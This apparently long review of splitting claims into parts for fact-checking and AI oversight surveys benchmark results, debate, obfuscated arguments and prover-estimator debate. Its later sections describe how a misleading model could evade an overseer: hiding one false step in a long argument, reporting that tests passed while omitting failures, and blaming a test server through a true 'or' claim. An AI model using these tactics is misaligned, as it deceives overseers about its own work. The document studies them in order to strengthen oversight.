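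Potash's items have known answers, so they can be used to test how well the gap warns of errors. Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap exceeded 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1. Part of this relationship follows mathematically from the inequality above, but an overseer could still use the gap to choose which answers to investigate first.

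The gap doesn't show which answer to trust. The table gives average errors, in log-odds, on items with a gap above 0.5. It leaves out GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5, which had only two and four such items.

| Model | Cases | Error of direct answer | Error of combined answer | Combined answer closer to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 | 0.89 | 1.41 | 28% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 16 | 0.75 | 1.09 | 38% |
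| GLM 5.3 | 26 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 50% |
| Grok 4.7 | 20 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 50% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 | 1.68 | 1.25 | 64% |

Replacing the direct answer with the combined one would usually have helped Gemini and usually have hurt Haiku. An overseer with labeled examples could test which answer is more reliable for a particular model, but the result might not hold for another model.

The better route can also vary within a model. DeepSeek's combined answers were usually the worse ones, but one of its clearest errors was in a direct answer. The item concerned 300 batteries from an older and a newer production line. Technicians had charged some slowly and some fast, and had mostly chosen slow charging for the older line, whose batteries lasted better under it. Potash asked how likely a randomly chosen battery was to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly. DeepSeek answered 0.67, the share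 among the batteries that technicians had in fact charged slowly. That group contains too many from the older line. DeepSeek's estimates for the parts were all correct: 54% of the batteries came from the older line, and slow charging preserved 79% of those and 39% of the newer ones. Combined, they give the right answer:

0.54 × 0.79 + 0.46 × 0.39 ≈ 0.61

A match between a model's probabilities for the whole and for the parts is much weaker evidence that they are accurate than a mismatch is that some are wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, whose beliefs, like those of a consistent flat-earther, fit together but are wrong.

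Less extreme cases are probably more common. Both routes use the same model, so if it misreads a document or trusts a bad source, the error may affect the direct answer and the estimates for the parts equally. A reasoning model may also reach its direct answer by estimating the parts and combining them, in which case the second route mostly repeats the first. Even where the gap was at most 0.1, the direct answers in Potash's data were wrong by 0.21 to 0.41 log-odds on average. Near 50%, this is about 5 to 10 percentage points, though some of the error comes from differences in how a model translates words such as "usually" into numbers.

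## Whether checking the parts gives better verdicts on the whole

The verdicts on a claim and its parts can agree and still be wrong, so accuracy has to be tested separately. The most direct evidence on whether splitting improves accuracy comes from automated fact-checking. Researchers give the same truth detector the same claims, first whole and then in parts, and compare both sets of verdicts with human labels. These detectors compare claims with documents, not with a model's beliefs, so the experiments can't show whether splitting would help an overseer catch a model saying something it believes is false.

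### From a sentence to a verdict

The usual pipeline splits a claim into parts, looks for evidence on each part, judges each part against that evidence and combines the verdicts. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a sentence from an interview summary, which says that some airlines consider both weather and labor problems beyond their control, but experts disagree. The sentence has four parts: what the airlines say about weather, what they say about labor, and the experts' disagreement on each. In the interview, the expert accepts the excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labor. The interview therefore supports every part except the experts' disagreement about weather. Under the usual rule, that one unsupported part is enough to reject the whole sentence.

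Tang and colleagues label a part "unsupported" whether the document contradicts it or doesn't mention it, so a poor search for evidence can get a true claim rejected.

Some researchers use a softer rule. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, avoid relying on the lowest score because a single mistake by the checker would then decide the verdict. Their checkers give each of the n parts a score s between 0 and 1, and they combine the scores with the harmonic mean:

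combined score = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

One method accepts a claim if the harmonic mean of its parts' scores is above 0.5. Two parts with scores of 0.9 and one with 0.1 give 0.25, so the claim fails. But ten parts with scores of 0.9 and one with 0.1 give 0.52, so a long text can pass even when the checker clearly rejects one of its parts.

FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, popularized scoring by atomic facts. Its percentage score suits biographies, because an all-or-nothing verdict would treat a biography with one wrong date the same as a wholly invented one. But FActScore results can't show whether splitting improves verdicts on the whole text, because a percentage isn't such a verdict. The method also takes a lot of computation. Tang and colleagues calculate that a biography of 110–150 words has 26–41 parts, and checking each against five documents takes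 130–205 judgments.

### Evidence that splitting helps

Tran and colleagues describe how a checker that judges a whole claim directly can wrongly accept it when strong evidence for two of its three parts outweighs a contradiction of the third. In one of their examples, the verdict depended on a detail about the degeneration of certain neurons, and judging that part separately gave the right answer. However, they describe their rule for combining the verdicts on the parts inconsistently, once as rejecting a claim if any part is refuted and once as taking a majority vote, which could repeat the same mistake.

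Roy Dipta and Ferraro, whose method removes hidden assumptions from questions, report gains of 2–5% with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o4-mini and the open-weight QwQ-32B. They tried three prompts for the final verdict, two of their own and one from *MiniCheck*. The table shows balanced accuracy, in percent, on biomedical claims (BioNLI) and claims from Wikipedia (WiCE).

| Prompt | BioNLI, claim only | BioNLI, with questions | WiCE, claim only | WiCE, with questions |
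|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their first prompt | 72.3 | 77.7 | 73.4 | 76.4 |
| Their second prompt | 73.7 | 76.6 | 76.4 | 79.0 |
| *MiniCheck* prompt | 77.6 | 78.3 | 80.7 | 82.3 |

The gain from splitting claims into questions shrinks to less than two points with the best prompt. On WiCE, switching from the first prompt to the best one raised accuracy by seven points without any splitting, which is more than splitting added under any prompt. Removing hidden assumptions from the questions also didn't help on WiCE with either of the researchers' own prompts. With the first one, accuracy was 78.2% with ordinary questions, about two points higher than with the rewritten ones.

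The model sees the questions next to the evidence and judges the whole claim once, so this method doesn't combine verdicts on the parts either. When Roy Dipta and Ferraro added a step that answered each question first, results often got worse. They suspect that errors in those answers led to errors in the final judgment.

### The same claims judged whole and in parts

Tang and colleagues ran a larger comparison on a benchmark of about 13,000 claims, mostly sentences written by language models, from ten datasets. They split the claims in nine datasets, usually into two to four parts, and rejected a claim if any part lacked support. The claims in the tenth dataset were already atomic. The table gives average balanced accuracy in percent.

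| Checker | Whole | Parts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3 | 75.6 | +0.3 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7 | 73.3 | −1.4 |
| MiniCheck-RBTA | 72.7 | 73.2 | +0.5 |
| MiniCheck-DBTA | 72.6 | 72.7 | +0.1 |
| AlignScore | 70.4 | 71.5 | +1.1 |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9 | 69.1 | +1.2 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5 | 64.6 | −1.9 |
| SummaC-CV | 62.1 | 58.8 | −3.3 |

Splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy but doubled the cost of running the benchmark, from $107 to $212. Across the datasets, it multiplied time and cost by two to four. Tang and colleagues recommend against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy, though they note that it can show which part of a claim failed. They also say it may help in the search for evidence, which they didn't test because every claim came with its documents.

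The MiniCheck models in the table may gain little from splitting claims because their training already teaches them to check every part. For the training data, GPT-4 wrote documents in which each fact in a claim needed two sentences to support it. It then wrote new versions that each omitted one of those sentences, which usually left one fact, and therefore the claim, unsupported. Because the same claim appears both with and without full support, the model has to check each fact. The best of these models has only 770 million parameters but nearly matched GPT-4 on whole claims, at less than 1/400 of the cost.

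Hu and colleagues found that splitting claims had larger effects, mostly losses, when a system also had to search for evidence. They compared unsplit claims with three splitting prompts. The VeriScore prompt extracts only verifiable facts and produced the fewest parts, while the FActScore prompt produced the most. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

| Texts | Checker | Whole | VeriScore prompt | WiCE prompt | FActScore prompt |
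|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia claims | MiniCheck-7B | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck-7B | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

MiniCheck-7B, a larger model in the same family, was good at judging whole Wikipedia claims, and every way of splitting them made it worse. AlignScore did little better than guessing, and splitting raised its score by up to two points, which was too little to make it useful.

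The ChatGPT answers were about twice as long as the Wikipedia claims. On these answers, the WiCE prompt raised MiniCheck-7B's F1 score from 48% to 68%, but its balanced accuracy rose by only two points. Most of the F1 gain therefore seems to come from the checker accepting more answers, with little improvement in telling good answers from bad ones. The dataset has only 184 answers, so a two-point difference could easily be due to chance. The seven-point loss for GPT-4o-mini with the FActScore prompt is less likely to be.

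### Why the results differ

Hu and colleagues explain the mixed results as a trade-off. Parts are easier to judge than the whole, but splitting introduces its own errors and each extra search can return misleading evidence. Let A be the checker's accuracy on texts of a given complexity, e the chance of an error from one search, and E the combined effect of errors from splitting and from all the searches. Then:

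accuracy without splitting = A(whole) × (1 − e)

accuracy with splitting = A(parts) × (1 − E)

In an invented example, e is 5% and E is 15%. Splitting would improve a weak checker, with an accuracy of 60% on whole claims and 80% on parts, from 57% to 68%. A strong checker, with accuracies of 85% and 90%, would fall from 81% to 77%. This fits an earlier result that Hu and colleagues cite, in which splitting improved ChatGPT's verdicts and worsened GPT-4's.

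The formula is only a rough guide. Hu and colleagues did not measure e or E. A(parts) also doesn't fall as the number of parts grows, which makes splitting look better than it does under the break-even condition for conjunctions.

Their clearest evidence for the trade-off comes from varying the length of the text and the number of parts separately. They assembled 3,000 passages of one to nine sentences from Bing Chat answers and had GPT-4o split each into a fixed number of parts. The table shows some of the resulting F1 scores, in percent.

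| Sentences in passage | Unsplit | Best score with splitting | Number of parts at best score | Nine parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 93 | 2 | 85 |
| 3 | 85 | 88 | 3 | 79 |
| 5 | 75 | 86 | 3 or 4 | 79 |
| 7 | 70 | 79 | 3 | 76 |
| 9 | 62 | 73 | 6 | 62 |

Splitting a single sentence lowered the score, while splitting passages of five or more sentences raised it by about ten points with the best number of parts. That number was usually no higher than the number of sentences, so the parts were far coarser than FActScore's atomic facts. The gains are somewhat optimistic because the best number of parts was chosen using the same passages on which the gains were measured. The rows aren't directly comparable because a longer passage is more likely to contain a false sentence.

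In another test, Hu and colleagues lengthened the Wikipedia claims by adding the sentences that came before them. MiniCheck-7B's balanced accuracy on the unsplit texts fell from 80.0% to 55.5%, and splitting now helped by at most one point. The researchers kept the original labels even though the added sentences might lack support, so some labels may be wrong.

#### The quality of the split

Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o look for faults in the splits. It found that the FActScore prompt tended to break simple facts into redundant pieces and that the VeriScore prompt tended to drop context. They then had the faults corrected and ran the checker again. On the ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy with the FActScore prompt rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the 65.3% it reached without splitting. Most of the accuracy lost by splitting in that case therefore came from bad splits,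 which can be fixed. With the VeriScore prompt, the correction added only one percentage point.

Faults in a split can also have little effect on the score. *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking answers to veterinary questions, had problems in 11 of the 120 splits that researchers inspected, such as a slight change in meaning or an unresolved pronoun. Correcting these by hand changed the affected scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 averaged over all 120.

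#### Evidence for each part

A good split may still fail if the checker can't tell which evidence belongs to which part. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* isolates this problem using 399 Twitter rumors about breaking news. Annotators labeled each part and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label. The researchers then gave Qwen3-14B, an open-weight reasoning model, the whole claim with different combinations of parts, labels and evidence, and asked it to judge whether the claim was true or false. They scored its verdicts by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false claims.

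| What the model received | All the evidence, repeated for each part | Only the evidence marked for each part |
|---|---|---|
| Parts with human labels | 58.7% | 62.7% |
| Parts without labels | 58.1% | 54.9% |
| Parts with labels from Qwen3-14B | 43.4% | 59.6% |

Without splitting, the model scored 56.4%. The only clear improvement required people to pick out the evidence for each part and label the parts correctly, which is most of the work of fact-checking. The last row is from a smaller set of claims, and its scores varied by about four points between runs, so 59.6% is not reliably better than no splitting.

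The model scored only 62.7% even when it had the right label for every part. This is surprising, because if those labels determined whether the whole claim was true, a simple rule for combining them should get nearly every claim right. The model may have combined the labels badly, or the labels may not have contained enough information. Annotators saw only articles from within two days of each event and marked about a third of the parts as unverified.

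On two other datasets, where nobody had matched evidence to parts, adding unlabeled parts did not help. The score fell from 75.5% to 68.8% on claims from many fields, and from 73.7% to 72.5% on claims about COVID-19, although the second drop could be due to chance.

When Qwen3-14B labeled the parts, it called 24% of them false, compared with 9% for the annotators. Under the usual rule, that many false alarms would cause many true claims to be judged false. The researchers argue that a model that answers "unverified" more often would do less harm, but their results don't clearly support this. A more cautious model in their study rarely called a part false, yet its labels gave almost the same scores as Qwen's.

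#### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model may consider the parts of a claim without being told to, in which case splitting the claim would help less. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) supports this with a test on claims about numbers. The researchers had a model produce several lines of reasoning for each claim and select among them. These already covered different aspects of the claim, and adding yes-or-no questions about its parts lowered the model's performance, mainly because some questions about side issues drew the reasoning away from the main point.

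The checkers in all these comparisons are much weaker than current frontier models. If stronger checkers gain less from splitting, as the results of Hu and colleagues suggest, it may do little for a frontier model that checks a short claim against a document. Splitting could still help with long texts, where even a strong checker may overlook one wrong detail among dozens of correct ones.

### Learning how finely to split

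If the best number of parts depends on the checker, a system could learn that number from the checker's responses. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, first measured how confident three small checkers were about claims containing different numbers of facts. They define confidence as the absolute difference between the probabilities a checker gives to "true" and "false". With retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident about claims with one fact, an older 7-billion-parameter Llama model about claims with two, and a specialized version of Google's T5 about claims with four. Splitting every claim into single facts would therefore suit only Llama 3 8B.

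Lu and colleagues then trained a small network to decide whether to split each part in two again. The network's reward was the resulting increase in the checker's confidence. Confidence can be measured without labels, and it correlated strongly with accuracy in their data (0.88), but a checker can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

This seems to have happened in some of Lu and colleagues' tests. Compared with four fixed splitting methods, a learned method raised confidence by 0.07 on claims with two or four facts. On text from PerplexityAI, it also raised accuracy by 0.12 on average. But on four-fact claims from ChatGPT, it lowered accuracy in every test. With retrieved evidence, its accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.81–0.89 for the fixed methods. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to ChatGPT's claims being harder to verify.

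Another explanation is that the learned method mainly made the checker accept more claims. Several fixed methods had accuracies of exactly 0.835 on the four-fact ChatGPT claims and 0.392 on those from PerplexityAI. They would get these accuracies by rejecting every claim if 83.5% of the ChatGPT claims and 39.2% of the PerplexityAI claims were false. A method that accepted more claims would then gain accuracy on PerplexityAI and lose it on ChatGPT, even if it was no better at telling true claims from false ones.

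Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, train the splitter itself and leave the checker, MiniCheck-7B, unchanged. Their splitter is Llama 3.1 8B. It first learns from examples written by a much larger model, then practices with a reward that has three components. One is for correct formatting, and another is for meeting a checklist of good splitting, as judged by a third model. The last depends on the checker's verdict:

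verdict reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the geometric mean of the checker's probabilities for the parts, and y is 1 if the original text is supported and 0 if it isn't. Unlike confidence, this reward requires labeled texts. The table gives averages over six test sets.

| Splitter | Parts per text | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, FActScore prompt | 22.9 | 64.3% | 65.5% |
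| Llama 3.1 8B, VeriScore prompt | 8.3 | 69.6% | 69.8% |
| Method of Lu and colleagues | 1.7 | 64.7% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, new prompt, no training | 7.8 | 68.5% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, new prompt, no training | 8.7 | 70.5% | 71.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, new prompt, trained | 8.1 | 71.4% | 71.8% |

Training let the 8B model slightly outperform a model fifty times its size. Lu and colleagues' method did about as well as the FActScore prompt, but it used a different checker, so the comparison isn't exact. On long Bing Chat answers, their method accepted 94% of the supported ones but caught only 8% of the unsupported ones. The trained splitter accepted only 61% of the supported answers but caught 50% of the unsupported ones. It split these answers into about 31 parts each, and its balanced accuracy on them was 55.5%, which is still close to guessing.

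The checklist was important. When Magomere and colleagues left it out and rewarded an otherwise untrained model only for format and the checker's verdict, the model learned to produce fewer parts. Its macro-F1 rose from 67.5% to 72.7% on text like its training data but fell from 68.6% to 64.9% on the ChatGPT answers that Hu and colleagues had used. The fully trained splitter also did worse with a checker it hadn't trained with, averaging about 66% balanced accuracy, compared with 71% with the original checker and 62% for the untrained version.

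The main results of both studies compare ways of splitting with each other, not with leaving the text unsplit. For the ChatGPT answers, the results of Hu and colleagues provide a rough unsplit baseline, since they used the same checker, web search and combining rule. MiniCheck-7B had a balanced accuracy of 56.8% on the unsplit answers and 56.4% with the trained splitter. On those answers, training the splitter seems only to have avoided the losses that come from splitting badly.

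## What an overseer gains, and how a misleading model can exploit splitting

Most of the errors described so far are unintentional, such as bad splits, checker mistakes and probes that track the wrong feature. An overseer may also face a model that words a claim to hide a weakness it has detected. Splitting the claim helps the overseer in several ways, but each depends on an assumption that a misleading model may violate.

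### What splitting could give an overseer

A person may be able to judge the parts of a claim even if the whole is too complex. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of two models arguing over a large software change. The argument narrows from the whole change to one function, then to one step in that function, and finally to which version of a library runs in production. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

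Splitting a claim helps an overseer only if the claim rests on steps a person can follow. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) points out that experts are often right to be 90% confident in something without being able to write out an argument a layperson could check. Their confidence may come from having seen many similar cases.

Splitting can also locate an error, as long as the separate verdicts are right and not only the combined one.

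An overseer with little time can start with the parts that the detector rates most likely to be false. This works if false parts tend to be rated more doubtful than true ones, which a misleading model will try to prevent. If one of 20 parts is false and the ratings are uninformative, checking three parts finds the error only 15% of the time.

Finally, judging each step separately can improve training. A model that gets nine steps right and one wrong can receive credit for the nine, whereas a single verdict on the result would penalize all ten. But if training rewards steps that only look right, the model will produce more of them. Barnes and Christiano expect this problem wherever nobody has the correct answers.

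### Factored cognition and debate

Factored cognition is the idea of settling a hard question by settling many small ones. According to the factored cognition hypothesis, much of what a model knows has a supporting argument, perhaps a very long one, in which a person could understand every step.

One way to use this idea is iterated amplification, which Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021). A model first learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then splits a larger task among copies of that model, and a new model learns to imitate the whole team. Repeating this should produce one model that does the work of an enormous tree of people, each handling a small piece.

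Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, lets a human judge a claim without working through the whole tree of smaller claims beneath it. One model defends the claim by splitting it into parts, and its opponent chooses a part to dispute. They repeat this with the disputed part until the disagreement is simple enough for the human to judge. If every claim splits into ten parts and there are six levels, the tree ends in a million small claims, but the judge has to decide only one of them. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the speaker hopes that every answer people rely on will rest in this way on something a person fully understood.

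The overseer's saving depends on the opponent knowing which part to dispute. The original mathematical results guaranteed this by assuming both debaters had unlimited computing power.

### Answering the parts separately

An early experiment tested whether splitting makes a model's written reasoning a better guide to how it reached its answer. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, gave a model from the Claude 1.3 family 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. They compared three ways of answering:

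- The model reasons step by step.
- The model writes sub-questions and answers them, all in one conversation.
- The model writes sub-questions, answers each in a separate conversation that doesn't include the original question, and then uses those answers to answer the original.

The researchers then cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. If the final answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the reasoning, so higher sensitivity to these changes is better. They also added misleading hints to the prompt, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user.

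| Measure | Step by step | Sub-questions together | Sub-questions separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with misleading hints (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Answering the sub-questions separately did best on all three measures of faithfulness but lowered accuracy by about four points. Splitting alone made the model more vulnerable to hints, so the protection against them seems to come from keeping the original question out of the separate conversations.

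The protection is incomplete because the model saw the original question, including any hint, both when it wrote the sub-questions and when it gave the final answer. A deliberately deceptive model could therefore steer the result at either point. The experiment also used a 2023 model that wasn't deliberately deceptive, so its results are weak evidence about current reasoning models and even weaker evidence about deceptive ones.

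### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano found a more basic problem when they tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters might know the conclusion was wrong, but neither could point to the wrong step. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

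Suppose an argument has 100 steps and needs all of them. Every step is true in the honest version, while the dishonest version has exactly one false step, and nobody knows which. An overseer starts out considering the two versions equally likely. The table shows what the overseer learns from checking steps at random and finding no error.

| Steps checked | Chance of finding the error, if there is one | Probability that the argument is flawed, if no error turns up |
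|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 47% |
| 50 | 50% | 33% |
| 90 | 90% | 9% |
| 95 | 95% | 5% |

Ten checks barely change the overseer's mind. Combining probabilities doesn't help either, because the dishonest version is another case of the lottery paradox, this time constructed deliberately. Each step has a 99% chance of being true, and multiplying these gives 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, but the chance that all 100 are true is zero.

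Such arguments are easy to construct in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a claim A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". On the textbook reading of "if", exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The debater can split both assertions again in the same way. After seven rounds, there are 128 steps, exactly one of them false, and the debater doesn't need to know which.

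Even a faithful split, whose parts are jointly equivalent to the whole, can hide an error. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number is prime when it is actually the product of two huge primes. A quick test can show that the claim is false without finding the factors. But the debater divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into 100 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these smaller claims is false, and finding it means factoring the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time.

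Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. They are more worried about their physics arguments, which looked much like honest ones. Honest arguments were also long, with around 30 claims in less than half of the argument. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step, which is probably too much to expect. However, Barnes and Christiano hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

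Amplification has the same weakness. A model may split a question into parts that it can't answer reliably, and the split can look good unless someone works through the whole tree of subquestions.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that random checks are enough only if an argument is short or robust. A robust argument fails only if many of its steps are wrong. If at least 20 of the 100 steps had to be false for the conclusion to fail, checking ten at random would find a false step in a failed argument about 90% of the time.

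### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate that does not require finding the hidden error. One model, the prover, defends an answer and does all the splitting, while the other, the estimator, only gives probabilities.

1. The prover states its answer, and the estimator gives a probability p that the claim in question is true.
2. The prover says whether p is too low, too high or about right, then splits the claim into a few parts.
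3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false among the parts.
4. A program draws one combination at random using those probabilities and works out the combined verdict, 1 for true or 0 for false.
5. The prover chooses one part, and the process repeats from step 2 with the estimator's probability for that part as the new p.
6. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the random draw.

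In each round, the prover receives

reward = weight × direction × (verdict − p)

where the direction is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also receives a small payment at the start, which is larger on average if the estimator agrees with its answer.

Suppose the estimator gives "A and B" a probability of 0.3, and the prover says this is too low. If the estimator then treats A and B as independent and gives each 0.9, the combined verdict is "true" 81% of the time. On average, the prover gains 0.81 − 0.3 = 0.51 times the weight. The estimator therefore loses for giving incoherent probabilities and, in the last round, for giving wrong ones.

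Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten parts, one of them false, and neither model knows which. The estimator assigns probabilities to combinations of parts as well as to single parts, so it can give each part a probability of 0.9 and the conjunction of all ten a probability of 0. If the prover picks a part and says that 0.9 is too low, a human judge will find the part true nine times out of ten, and the prover will gain 0.1 each time. The other time it will lose 0.9, so its average gain is zero. The honest model doesn't have to point to the false part, as it did in ordinary debate, because the prover now has to point to a wrong probability and can't find one.

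#### The theorem and its assumption

Let d be the number of levels of splitting. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about the prover's average reward:

honest prover: average reward ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

any prover: average reward ≤ (share of correct answers)/ρ^(d+1) + η

The guarantee for an honest prover holds against every estimator, on all but a small share of questions. The prover must be able to answer every part correctly, and its split must be stable, as measured by ρ. The limit on any prover's reward holds for a suitable estimator even if the split is unstable. The error term η shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. Together, these results mean that a prover with a stable argument does best by answering correctly.

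A split is ρ-stable if changing each part's truth value with a probability of at most ε changes the combined verdict with a probability of at most ρε. Suppose the claim is that most of 90 studies find that a drug works, and 60 of them do. The claim becomes false if 15 of those 60 are wrong. If the 15 are chosen at random, each of the 60 has a 25% chance of being wrong, but the verdict changes every time, so ρ is 4. For a conjunction of 100 true parts, making one random part false also changes the verdict every time, but each part changes only 1% of the time, so ρ is 100.

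A true "and" claim with many parts is therefore unstable, and so is an "or" claim whose parts are all false. Ordinary errors on the parts also accumulate fastest in these cases. Training also requires many debates, because the number needed for a useful signal grows roughly as ρ^d. With six levels, ρ^d is about 4,000 if ρ is 4 and a million if ρ is 10.

The method works better for conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence than for mathematical proofs, where one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a formal proof checker for the mathematical parts of a debate. A prover defending a true claim still loses if every argument for it is unstable. An overseer who mainly worries about accepting false claims may be willing to reject some true ones.

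Other limits are more practical. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split, which is 64 for two parts but about a billion for ten. The proof uses the correct answers to construct the estimator, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training would find one. The guarantees also concern averages over many questions. The paper contains no experiments with language models. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects the definition.

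### True parts that make a misleading whole

Obfuscation needs at least one false step, but a model can also mislead using only true statements. A coding agent that reports "I ran the tests, and 412 passed" may have left out that nine others failed. Both parts of the report are true, so checking them separately doesn't reveal the omission.

Barnes and Christiano saw this tactic in their debates. The honest debater had to choose one of the opponent's claims to dispute, but every claim was correct. To fix this, they added a question to each round that asked which conclusion was better, given these answers. The honest debater could then dispute the step from the answers to the conclusion.

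#### Changing the order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark of stories whose events are real but told in the wrong order. In the paper's example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. If the story puts the outing first, it seems to have provoked the violence.

The researchers started with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new story by adding one event at a time, presenting each as the next thing to happen. The number of event pairs in reverse order determined which of four difficulty levels a story belonged to. In a sample of 200 false stories, human annotators judged that at least 96% at each level changed the meaning and at least 98% kept the events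 intact.

The table shows how well several methods distinguished the correct summaries from the false stories, measured by AUROC. FActScore, DoveScore and the direct verdict all used GPT-4o mini.

| Method | 80–90% of pairs reversed | 55–65% | 30–40% | 5–15% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (atomic claims) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AlignScore (sentences) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
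| Direct verdict on the whole | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| DoveScore (atomic claims and order) | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Splitting the stories into atomic claims reduced the same model's performance from modest to chance. This is a clear case where judging the whole is better, but a richer split can recover the loss. DoveScore, which Zheng and colleagues propose, separates events from facts that don't depend on order, checks them all, and compares the order of the correct events in the story with their order in the source:

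DoveScore = α × (share of events that are correct) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of other facts that are correct)

Here α is the fraction of facts that are events. If a story has eight events and two other facts, all correct, and its order score is 0.4, its DoveScore is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.52, or 52%. FActScore would give the same story 100%.

Zheng and colleagues describe these stories as lies made of true statements. But the order of events is also one of each story's claims, as it is in "ran the tests and committed the code", and that order is false. The atomic claims were true only because splitting removed the order. DoveScore's advantage over the direct verdict is only one point, and a stronger model than GPT-4o mini might judge the whole stories much better.

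#### Implying something false

A faithful split covers what a claim commits its author to, but readers often infer more. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in their position paper, *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, that this makes logic a poor test for misleading claims. They criticize systems that translate claims into formulas and accept any formula that follows from known facts.

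Suppose the only known fact is that tariffs on France will rise by 10%. Each of these claims follows from it:

- Tariffs on France or on some other European countries will rise by 10%. (Readers infer that other countries may be affected.)
- It is possible that tariffs on France will rise by 10%. (Readers infer that they may not.)
- If interest rates don't fall, tariffs on France will rise by 10%. (Readers infer that a fall in interest rates would prevent the rise.)

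An overseer who splits an "or" claim can normally stop checking once one part proves true. A coding agent that knows its own typo broke a test could report that "either a typo or the test server caused the failure". The report is true, but it may lead a programmer to inspect the server.

Chan and colleagues propose having a language model list the conclusions that readers would probably draw, then checking those too. The claim's score would be the share of these conclusions that the evidence supports. They haven't tested this. Listing these conclusions resembles predicting fact-checkers' implied questions, and the model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned did that badly when it saw only the claim. Current models may do much better, but they may also invent conclusions that no reader would draw.

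Chan and colleagues argue that a model trained to get past a logical filter could learn logical tricks, even if people who spread falsehoods prefer simple assertions. They also question the suggestion to show users the logical derivation and let them decide, because they doubt that many users would read it or notice what was misleading.

### Scores that trivial parts can inflate

The score that Chan and colleagues propose, like FActScore, is the share of parts that are supported, and a model can raise such a score by adding obviously true parts. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a biography of Joe Biden that repeatedly says he is human. To measure the effect, they fine-tuned two small models to write biographies full of either trivial or repetitive statements.

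| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

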